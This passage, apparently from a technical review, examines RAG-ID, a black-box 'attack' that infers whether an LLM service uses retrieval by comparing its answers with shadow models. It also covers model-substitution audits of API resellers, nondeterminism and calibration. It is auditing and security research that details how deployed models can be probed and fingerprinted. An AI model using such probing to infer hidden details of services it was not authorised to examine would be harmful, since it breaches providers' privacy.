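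Retrieval also changes how models respond when neither the model nor the database has the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to Minecraft after the date of the database. The models answered that they lacked the information in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Without documents, they more often guessed or denied that the feature existed. This difference is useful for an embedding test because even a search that finds nothing relevant can turn a guess into a refusal.

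The wording of the prompt can have just as large an effect. In the same study, with the retrieval method unchanged, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct admitted missing information in 35.7% of cases with the study's usual retrieval prompt and in 75.7% with a template written for a model trained to say "I don't know". A provider's choice of instructions could therefore make retrieval much easier or harder to detect.

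The fixed refusal phrase may also separate the two sets of scores by raising the plain ones. LLaMA-2-7B got few HotpotQA questions right without documents, yet its plain answers were the most consistent of any model's. If many of them were the same three-word refusal, that would explain the consistency. A model without a prescribed phrase might guess a different name each time or word its refusals differently, which would lower the plain scores and bring them closer to the retrieval scores.

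Refusals can't be the whole explanation. Retrieval raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 20 points on HotpotQA for five of the six models, so the documents supplied new facts in many cases. The case is less clear for GPT-4o, which lost slightly more correct answers with retrieval than it gained. Some of the lost answers may have become refusals.

Jiang and colleagues did not vary the instruction, so their results can't show how much of the gap it caused. A direct check would keep the same passages but use an instruction that lets the model draw on its own knowledge. If accuracy stayed above 90%, the refusals would matter little. Counting how many of the correctly detected answers were refusals would also help.

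### A favourable shadow and older models

An attacker who knows the target's model may not know its prompt, but in this experiment the shadow received exactly the same plain prompt as the plain service. The effect of the phrase about Tim Cook suggests roughly how much sharing the prompt helped. The table shows the average similarity between GPT-3.5-Turbo's plain answers and three other sets of answers from the same model.

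| Question set | Plain answers, same prompt | Plain answers, phrase added | Retrieval answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Natural Questions | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| MS MARCO | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.70 |

On two of the three question sets, an irrelevant seven-word phrase changed plain answers more than retrieval did. If a plain service put such a phrase before every question and the attacker's shadow did not, the test would probably falsely indicate retrieval. The accuracy above 90% therefore depends on the shadow having the same instructions as the target, as well as the same model.

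The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in the experiment, and OpenAI plans to retire the GPT-4o version on January 14, 2027. The newest model Jiang and colleagues tried was GPT-5, which is due to be shut down on December 11, 2026. They tested it only as a target whose model and database the attacker did not know.

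Newer models know more, so retrieval may change fewer of their answers to general questions. GPT-4o's results on HotpotQA fit this, but its near-perfect results on the other two question sets don't, and one model is too few to establish a trend. Newer models do still refuse, however. Thakur and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's release date and how often it admitted missing information with retrieval. The effect of adding documents varied greatly between models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from admitting missing information in 3.7% of cases to 71.3%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went only from 8.7% to 13.0%. When the database has no answer, a shadow comparison would therefore have many new refusals to detect in Gemini 3 Flash and very few in Qwen3-Next.

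## What it takes for a shadow to match a deployed service

Jiang and colleagues could make the shadow identical to the target because they set up both, using fixed, dated versions of OpenAI's models. Someone testing a deployed service usually knows at most the model's name. The service's answers also depend on the version of the weights, their numerical precision, the sampling settings, the system prompt, any output filter, and the software and hardware that run the model.

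A mismatch in any of these can lower the similarity scores of plain answers. In the earlier invented example with ten scores, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 raised no false alarms. If a mismatch lowered each plain score by 0.12, a threshold of 0.75 would wrongly flag one of the five plain answers, and 0.85 would flag all five. A customer checking a provider's claim would then conclude that a service without retrieval was searching its library as advertised.

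### Weights and precision

A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently introduce new or fine-tuned versions, and notes that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" to help users track such changes. An update that makes the model refuse more often or gives it newer facts would lower its plain scores against a shadow running the old version.

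Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test uses the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), which for one prompt is

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here *a* and *a′* are two answers from the reference, *b* and *b′* are two from the service, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The first two terms measure how closely each model's own answers match, and the third measures how closely the reference's answers match the service's.

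Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and the service 50% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two reference answers then agree with probability 0.68, two service answers with probability 0.50, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.50, so the MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both answered "yes" 80% of the time, the MMD would be 0, even though individual answers would still often disagree. Unlike the MMD, the embedding test does not correct for how often a model disagrees with itself. It uses a threshold fixed in advance, which is no longer right if the service's answers vary more than they did during calibration.

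With an average of ten samples per prompt, the MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the 1,000 training examples, the MMD test detected the change more than half the time. Such a shift may not change the result of the embedding test, which only registers changes large enough to push a single answer past the threshold.

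Matching the service's numerical precision probably matters less than matching its model version. Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was about chance, ranging from 48.7% to 51.65%. The same kind of classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time.

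*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared quantization with other changes. The test requests one answer per prompt from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among the 100 by how predictable its wording is under the local model. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the test's power, averaged over providers that alter anywhere from none to all of their answers.

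| Change to the model | Average power |
|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |

A jailbreak prompt is meant to change a model's behaviour drastically, so an ordinary system prompt would have a smaller effect. The comparison still suggests that matching the service's instructions matters more to an attacker than matching its 8-bit rounding.

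### Instructions, settings and filters

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much small changes to the prompt affect a model's answers. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, repeating a prompt exactly gave answers with an average overlap of 0.89, where 1 means complete overlap. Slight changes to the prompt lowered the overlap to 0.63, most of the way to the 0.52 measured for exact repeats at a temperature of 0.7.

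A system prompt can change while the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X. Routine instructions would also affect a retrieval test. If a medical service without retrieval tells its model to add a warning to every answer and the shadow has no such instruction, the warning lowers every similarity score.

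If the target runs at a higher temperature than expected, its plain answers vary more and cause more false positives, while a lower temperature should usually do no harm. The attacker can't always match the setting, because some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't accept a temperature of zero, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes. Requesting the same temperature also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a Gemini 3 Pro endpoint (the address a program sends its requests to) that repeated itself in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. Its answers varied normally only after the researchers also set top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens.

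Reasoning models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) found no existing model audit method that checks this setting. A service that lowers the effort may answer a hard question differently from a shadow with the same weights and the default effort.

If an output filter replaces the model's answer with a standard refusal, the attacker compares that refusal with the shadow's real answer, and the embedding test will almost certainly report retrieval. Asking harmless questions should avoid most of these refusals. Smaller edits can also mislead an audit. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which made the MMD test reject the model every time. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. A missing space shouldn't affect the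 embedding test, but added headings or disclaimers probably would.

### Variation at temperature zero

A perfect copy of the model and its settings may still give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

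Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the main reason is changing server load, which changes the batch size. Setting a random seed doesn't help because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Batching isn't the only cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and still found differences when the server reused stored computations from an earlier prompt.

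According to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. A short factual answer would have ended well before that point, but short answers can also vary. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to list the faulty lines in computer programs, 13 times per program at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the set of programs, the list changed at least once in 42% to 87% of cases.

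*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This complicates retrieval tests, because the most useful questions are those the model can't answer confidently without documents. If a model is almost evenly split between a name and "I don't know", a rounding difference can produce the same large gap as a retrieved passage.

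Providers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slowed SGLang by 34.35% on average. An attacker should therefore expect some variation and measure it by sending the shadow the same questions repeatedly, at different times of day.

### Open-weight and closed models

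If the target's weights are public, the attacker can run the shadow locally and control its version, precision and settings. Copying the provider's serving software is harder. Cai and colleagues compared local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with several commercial services on 100 questions, always choosing the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly.

Differences in wording probably matter less for the shadow than they seem to, since two answers can differ by a word and mean the same. Hardware alone had little effect when Zhu and colleagues ran three models on two types of graphics processor. Their test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected for identical models. But Cai and colleagues caution that different serving software can make an MMD test reject a genuine model.

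For a closed model such as GPT-4o, the shadow has to be the model served through the vendor's own API. This can help the shadow match the target, which may run on the same servers and receive the same updates. But the attacker must trust that the API adds no search or hidden instructions. The vendor's chat application is especially difficult to match, because its system prompt, filters and even model version may differ from the API's. Zhu and colleagues' test can't check the match because it needs a local copy of the model.

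*KBF* (2026) uses a more practical definition of "the same" for services that resell access to closed models. A reseller passes if its answers differ from the official interface's answers no more than those answers differ among themselves, allowing for reasonable changes in temperature, surrounding software and servers. A retrieval test could similarly calibrate its threshold on shadow answers obtained under several plausible prompts and settings. With the resulting lower threshold, the test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more services that use retrieval.

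### Services that search only sometimes

Some services give the model a search tool and let it decide, question by question, whether to use it. If such a service searches on a share *r* of the attacker's questions, the test flags a share

r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

of its answers. With a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and searches on 30% of questions, the test flags 34%. A majority vote over eleven independent questions would then report retrieval only 13% of the time, although the service does use it.

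The attacker also has no single search-free answer to use as a baseline. Even when the target doesn't search, its prompt usually includes a description of the search tool and instructions on when to use it, which may change the answer. A shadow without the tool lacks those instructions, but a shadow with the tool may search too. The attacker could tell the shadow about the tool and discard any answer where it tries to search, but this would remove many of the questions most likely to make the target search.

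### How often a service differs from its label

Several audits have checked whether services deliver the model they advertise. Gao and colleagues applied their tests to commercial providers of open models, as did Zhu and colleagues. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded token probabilities every hour to look for changes over time.

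| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints from nine providers, four Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 commercial endpoints, three small open models | 2 differed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints from three resellers, late 2025 | 11 matched the wrong model, 3 more deviated substantially |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | 189 endpoints from ten providers, over four months | 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints |

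In the audit by Gao and colleagues, an endpoint passed if it matched Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed for every model. On the Wikipedia prompts, its Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases. By this measure, a shadow running the published weights would match Perplexity's endpoint no better than it would match GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the MMD compares wording at a temperature of 1, so short factual answers may differ less.

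Zhang and colleagues call the resellers "shadow APIs", a term unrelated to shadow models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. To identify the models, they used a tool that compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check, and two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On test endpoints whose model the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases, so its errors can't explain that many failures. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

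Passing the identification test didn't guarantee the same answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own interface. Its answers agreed with the official ones just under half the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers disabled or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A shadow using Google's interface would have had the right weights but still disagreed with these services about half the time, even with no retrieval involved.

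These rates don't apply to all LLM services, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately studied a poorly regulated part of the market. A company that buys directly from the model's developer avoids the resellers' substitutions. But passing one check doesn't show that a service will keep matching the original model. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) treated a provider's routing of requests as a random process and found that fidelity to the original model varied between routes.

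### Why a difference doesn't reveal its cause

*AgentProv* (2026) shows the difficulty with nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. For five of them, the provider counted more prompt tokens than the researchers did, which suggests hidden instructions. The MMD test rejected all five, and Zhu and colleagues' test rejected four. Neither test could establish whether the provider had replaced the model or only added a prompt.

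*DiFR* (2025) ran into a similar problem with public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Some providers' answers differed clearly from the reference, but the cause could have been heavy quantization or a harmless difference in how the provider formats a conversation. Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that differences in behaviour "do not identify the cause or the backend".

Retrieval adds another possible cause to the list, and it closely resembles a hidden prompt because both add text to the model's input. Conversely, an audit that compares an honest retrieval service with the plain model would probably conclude that the provider had substituted a different model.

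Token counts could sometimes show whether the cause is a fixed system prompt or retrieval. A fixed system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every request, whereas retrieved passages usually vary in length from question to question. This works only if the service reports how many tokens the model received, and a provider that wants to hide its retrieval can report only the tokens in the user's message.

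## Accuracy when the target model is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs can't choose an identical shadow. For this case, Jiang and colleagues replace the single shadow with a surrogate pool, several models that together stand in for the target. They take each of their six models in turn as the target and use the other five as the pool. For an attacker who doesn't know the database, Jiang and colleagues replace it in the same way with the other two of their three databases.

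### Keeping the closest of five answers

The attacker sends each question to the target and to all five models in the pool, then scores the target's answer against each of the five plain answers. Only the highest score counts:

s_max = max_α cos(E(R), E(R′_α)).

Here *R* is the target's answer, *R′_α* is the plain answer from pool member α, and *E* is the embedding model, as before. If the highest score is below the threshold, the test reports retrieval. Ten questions require ten queries to the target and fifty to the pool.

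Jiang and colleagues rejected the average of the five scores as too noisy, because some models in the pool may be very unlike the target. Those models' answers would lower the average even if the target never searched for anything. Three invented cases show how the two rules differ.

| Target's answer | Scores against the five shadows | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, two shadows agree | 1.00, 1.00, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
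| Retrieval, no shadow agrees | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Retrieval, one shadow knows the answer | 1.00, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the target and two of the shadow models output "I don't know," while the other three shadows output a writer's name. The mean makes the target's answer, which was generated without retrieval, look more like retrieval than the answer in the second row, which did use retrieval. The maximum ranks the two correctly because one good match is enough to show that a model could have given this answer without documents.

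In the third case, taking the maximum misclassifies a retrieval answer as plain because one shadow happens to produce a matching answer without retrieval. This error becomes more likely as the pool grows. If each shadow had an independent 20% chance of matching a retrieval answer, at least one of five would match it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

Real models are not independent, however. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A fifth shadow model therefore adds fewer matches, both useful and misleading, than the formula suggests.

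Jiang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the mean, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### Calibrating without the target

The attacker also needs a threshold, and can't compute one from a model that isn't in the pool. Jiang and colleagues solve this by rehearsing the attack inside the pool:

1. They remove one of the five models and treat it as the target.
2. They collect its answers to the calibration questions, with and without retrieval.
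3. They score each answer against the plain answers of the remaining four models and keep the highest score.
4. They choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, as in the white-box setting.
5. They repeat this for the other four models and average the five thresholds.

The rehearsal needs ten answers per question, five plain and five with retrieval, while white-box calibration needs three. With 6,000 calibration questions, that makes 60,000 answers instead of 18,000.

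The attacker also has to run five retrieval services on the target's database, which is easy if the database is Wikipedia. If it is a law firm's private library, knowing its name doesn't help, and the attacker has to calibrate as if the database were unknown.

When the attacker knows the model but not the database, the shadow model is again identical to the target model, so the attacker doesn't need a pool of models. The attacker performs the white-box calibration on each of the two substitute databases and averages the thresholds. The questions for the real attack also come from the substitute databases. For example, to test a service that searches MS MARCO, the attacker asks questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The reported accuracy is the average over the two.

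When both the target model and its database are unknown, the attacker combines the two procedures. Each of the five models stands in for the target on each of the two substitute databases, so the attacker needs ten retrieval services and averages the ten resulting thresholds.

The calibration assumes that the real target resembles the pool about as closely as the pool's members resemble one another. An unusual target can have plain scores well below the averaged threshold, and the test will then report retrieval even when the service uses none. The attack also takes the maximum over five shadows, rather than the four used in the rehearsal. An extra shadow can raise the maximum but not lower it, so scores should be a little higher in the attack, and the test will miss somewhat more retrieval than it did in the rehearsal.

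Garra and colleagues, whose method identifies a service's embedding model, handle unfamiliar targets differently. Their attacker had 19 candidate models, while the service could be using any of 53, and the attacker could answer that the right model was not among the candidates or decline to answer. A shadow comparison can't easily do the same. The natural sign of an unfamiliar target would be a poor match with every model in the pool, but RAG-ID already treats that as a sign of retrieval.

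### Results in the three settings

The table summarises accuracy across all 18 combinations of model and database. The means are simple averages of the 18 results, and guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Unknown to the attacker | Embedding test, mean | Embedding test, range | Token-probability classifier, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 61.1% | 45.5% to 76.0% | 58.9% |
| Database | 98.4% | 85.2% to 99.97% | 68.2% |
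| Both | 80.7% | 55.9% to 99.2% | 55.9% |

The embedding test loses most of its value when the attacker doesn't know the model, but very little when only the database is unknown. In the earlier example, an attacker scans 1,000 services, 100 of which use retrieval. If the test is equally accurate on services with and without retrieval, about 87% of the services it flags really use retrieval when only the database is unknown. That share drops to 32% when the database and model are both unknown, and to 15% when only the model is unknown. Picking at random would give 10%.

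The highest accuracy reported in the RAG-ID abstract, 99.97%, comes from the setting in which only the database is unknown. The abstract describes this as accuracy "with partial or no optional knowledge", which readers could mistake for a result where the attacker knows nothing about the service. The target and shadow models were both LLaMA-3-8B, and the target used the HotpotQA database. When the attacker knew neither the model nor the database, accuracy against the same target was 55.87%. Garra and colleagues cite RAG-ID as working under black-box API access and don't mention this drop in accuracy.

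### Only the database unknown

When the shadow model was identical to the target model, the test was more than 95% accurate in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo with the Natural Questions database, where accuracy was 85.22%.

The test was sometimes more accurate when the attacker did not know the database. For GPT-4o with the HotpotQA database, it reached 98.78% accuracy, while the white-box test stayed below 96%. The attacker's questions came from the other two question sets, which apparently suited the test better than HotpotQA's own questions.

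All three databases hold Wikipedia passages or ordinary web pages, though, so each can probably answer some of the questions written for the others. None resembles a hospital's or a law firm's collection. Questions outside the collection's subject might still reveal that such a service uses retrieval if its instructions make it decline whenever the search finds nothing useful, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

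RAG-ID describes a known target model as a more realistic setting than an unknown one, because other researchers have developed ways to identify the model a service runs. The 98% accuracy applies only if that identification, or the provider's label, is correct. At the resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited, a customer who trusted the label would often have used a single, wrong shadow model. RAG-ID doesn't report accuracy for that case, and it could well be lower than with a pool of shadow models.

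### Only the model unknown

Accuracy with an unknown model depended heavily on the questions.

| Target model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.74% | 54.20% | 72.67% |
| GPT-4o | 45.54% | 58.41% | 67.94% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.46% | 64.13% | 74.82% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 51.25% | 69.71% | 76.04% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.16% | 54.78% | 53.87% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.06% | 66.59% | 73.96% |
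| Mean | 52.0% | 61.3% | 69.9% |

The test was close to useless on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO it was correct about 70% of the time. Only LLaMA-3-8B stayed near chance on MS MARCO, and it also had the lowest self-agreement in the white-box comparison.

On balanced data, the overall mean accuracy of 61.1% means that the true positive rate is 22 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of plain services, it would catch only about 42% of retrieval services. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the difference is −9 points, so the test flagged plain services more often than retrieval services and did worse than chance.

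These results already include a vote over ten questions, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose a threshold is too high and flags 80% of retrieval answers but also 70% of plain ones. Accuracy on a single question is then 55%. A vote over eleven questions raises the two rates to 99% and 92%, and accuracy falls to about 53%. If the threshold instead flagged 55% and 45%, accuracy on a single question would still be 55%, but the vote would raise it to 63%. Accuracy can therefore be near 50% even when the scores contain some information about retrieval, if they were compared with the wrong threshold.

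Jiang and colleagues report only accuracy for the black-box settings, without separate error rates or an AUC, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy a better threshold could recover. This matters to an attacker because a poor threshold is easier to fix than a pool whose scores barely separate the two kinds of service.

Jiang and colleagues trained the token-probability classifier on the models in the pool, with and without retrieval, and then applied it to the target. The embedding test outperformed the classifier for every combination when the database was unknown, whether or not the model was also unknown. When only the model was unknown, the classifier was more accurate in 8 of the 18 cases, including 4 of the 6 on HotpotQA, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the embedding test consistently does better. For LLaMA-2-7B on HotpotQA, the classifier reached 76.62%,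 compared with 52.46% for the embedding test.

On HotpotQA, the classifier averaged 58.7% across the six models, while the embedding test averaged 52.0%. An attacker who knows the database but not the model might do better with the classifier on similar questions, provided the service returns token probabilities. But the classifier is also unreliable, scoring 45.69% for LLaMA-2-13B on Natural Questions.

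### Both unknown, and GPT-5

The embedding test was more accurate with both unknown than with only the model unknown in 17 of the 18 cases, even though the attacker knew less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that questions from more varied datasets helped. The table also includes GPT-5, which they tested only in this setting.

| Target model | HotpotQA database | Natural Questions database | MS MARCO database |
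|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.75% | 75.25% | 90.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.03% | 68.64% | 78.12% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 80.61% | 82.36% | 97.39% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 84.20% | 88.88% | 99.19% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 55.87% | 66.87% | 69.44% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.00% | 84.59% | 94.78% |
| GPT-5 | 81.32% | 83.40% | 73.78% |

Each column is labeled with the database that the target searched. The attacker's questions came from the other two sets, so the high scores in the last column are for services that searched web pages and were asked questions written for Wikipedia.

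On these figures, an attacker who knows the database but not the model could raise average accuracy from 61% to 81% by calibrating on other databases and asking other questions. The classifier's average instead fell from 58.9% to 55.9%, and its accuracy exceeded 60% in only four cases.

Accuracy also differed widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Over the three databases, it averaged 91% for LLaMA-2-13B and 64% for LLaMA-3-8B. An attacker who doesn't know the target model therefore can't tell how far to trust the attack's result.

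GPT-5 averaged 79.5%, slightly below the mean for the six older models but above GPT-4o's 74.9%, so the test still works to some extent on a newer model. GPT-5 had its lowest score with the MS MARCO database, where each of the older models had its highest. Jiang and colleagues don't specify which models were in the pool for GPT-5, and they give no result for it with an identical shadow, so it is unclear how much using the pool reduced accuracy.

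### Relatives in the pool

For some targets, the pool contained a closely related model. GPT-3.5-Turbo was in the pool when GPT-4o was the target, and vice versa. Each of the two sizes of LLaMA-2 was also in the other's pool. If related models answer alike, these targets were easier to approximate than a model from a company not represented in the pool, and the results may overstate the attack's accuracy.

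Some evidence suggests that related models give similar answers. In a comparison of 349 open models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average. Sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Two Llama models, one of which was probably built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

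The advantage is not always so clear. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared five Llama models on a creativity test and found that their answers were only slightly more alike than those of unrelated models, and the difference was not statistically significant.

RAG-ID's own results also don't show a clear advantage from having a related model in the pool. When only the target model was unknown, accuracy averaged 64.2% for Mistral-7B, which had no related model in the pool. That is about the same as for LLaMA-2-7B (63.8%) and LLaMA-2-13B (65.7%). Accuracy averaged only 59.2% and 57.3% for the two GPT models, even though the pool included the other GPT model each time.

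Calibration should have put Mistral-7B at a further disadvantage. Four of the five models treated as the target during calibration had a sibling among the remaining shadows, so their plain scores, and the thresholds fitted to them, may have been too high for a target without one. LLaMA-3-8B was in a similar position, with only the older LLaMA-2 models as relatives, and it did have the lowest average. With six models, these comparisons can't separate the effect of a sibling from other differences between the models. Repeating the tests with the siblings removed from the pool would measure that effect directly.

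Model family may also be a poor predictor of which models answer alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models gave answers relatively similar to those of other companies' models. The average similarity between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was 0.81, while the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A GPT model might therefore be useful in almost any pool.

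Even so, a different model is usually a weaker reference than the target itself. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Answers from the same model were more similar on all 390 prompts. Both studies used open-ended prompts and a temperature of 1, so their scores can't serve as thresholds for short factual answers.

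## Why a different model makes a weaker reference

When the attacker didn't know the target model, the average accuracy of the embedding test fell from above 90% to 61%. The services' answers were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the shadows' answers and the threshold fitted to them.

A target's answer can differ from a shadow's for three reasons. Sampling noise makes the same model's answers to a question vary between tries. Different models also have different knowledge and tendencies. Retrieval adds passages that the shadow doesn't receive. The attacker wants to measure the effect of retrieval, but the similarity score reflects all three.

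Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts asking them to name things such as a tree or a cheese, and ran each prompt eight times. DeepSeek V3.2's answers varied between runs on all but 7 prompts because of sampling noise. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the usual answer from other models was cheddar. Sampling noise doesn't explain this difference between models, and repeating the question to Fable 5 alone would never reveal it.

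Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured these effects without retrieval in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality, and sampling accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas per answer, the shares were 51% and 34%. Brainstorming leaves more room for variation than a factual question does, so these percentages won't apply to retrieval tests. Still, an identical shadow eliminates the differences between models and leaves the sampling noise, and on both measures the differences between models were larger.

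### Splitting the distance into parts

For a single question, let *t* be the average embedding of the target's plain answers, *u* the average embedding of its answers with retrieval, and *h* the average embedding of the shadow's plain answers. With vectors of length 1, the average squared distance between the target's answer and the shadow's is

plain service: ‖t − h‖² + noise

retrieval service: ‖u − h‖² + noise.

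The noise is the spread of each model's answers around their average, which retrieval may change somewhat. The distance for the retrieval service expands to

‖u − h‖² = ‖u − t‖² + ‖t − h‖² + 2(u − t)·(t − h).

The first term on the right is the effect of retrieval and the second is the difference between the models. The last term depends on the direction in which retrieval moves the answer.

If the shadow is identical to the target, *t* equals *h* and the last two terms vanish. A plain service then differs from the shadow only by noise, and retrieval can only add distance unless it makes the answers less variable. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on HotpotQA, the average similarities of 0.92 for the plain service and 0.53 for the retrieval service correspond to squared distances of 0.16 and 0.94, so noise made up about a sixth of the retrieval service's distance. Jiang and colleagues don't report how similar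 different models' plain answers were, so this calculation isn't possible for their surrogate pool.

With a different shadow, the last term can be negative, because retrieval can move the target's answer towards the shadow's. Suppose the shadow can answer without retrieval that Robert Erskine Childers came from England, and the target can't. A plain service answers "I don't know" and gets a low score against the shadow's "Robert Erskine Childers." A retrieval service finds the passage, names Childers and gets a score near 1, so the test misclassifies both services.

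### When the scores overlap

Another invented example with ten scores shows how a different shadow can affect the threshold. Five plain answers score 0.90, 0.75, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.12, and five retrieval answers score 0.85, 0.66, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.10. The retrieval scores are close to those in the earlier example with an identical shadow. The plain scores lay between 0.86 and 0.95 in that example, but here they cover almost the whole range because this shadow sometimes has less knowledge than the target and sometimes more.

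Ranked from highest to lowest, the scores alternate between retrieval answers and plain answers. A threshold therefore has a *J* of 0.2 if it catches one more retrieval answer than plain answers, and 0 otherwise. No threshold is more than 60% accurate on single questions.

| Threshold λ | TPR | FPR | Accuracy on one question | Accuracy after 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.2 | 0 | 60% | 51% |
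| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 62% |
| 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 60% | 51% |

The last column assumes that the questions are independent. Youden's index doesn't distinguish among these five thresholds, yet after a vote one of them is 75% accurate and two are barely better than guessing. Using a different model as the shadow therefore brings the two sets of scores closer together and makes the choice of threshold close to arbitrary. In the earlier example, the best thresholds formed one continuous range, and a small error within it made no difference.

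### What the models know

The six models in the RAG-ID experiments differed widely in their knowledge. The table gives the share of HotpotQA questions each answered correctly.

| Model | Plain | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.36% | 31.56% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 19.19% | 34.10% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 23.31% | 33.50% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25.08% | 42.31% |
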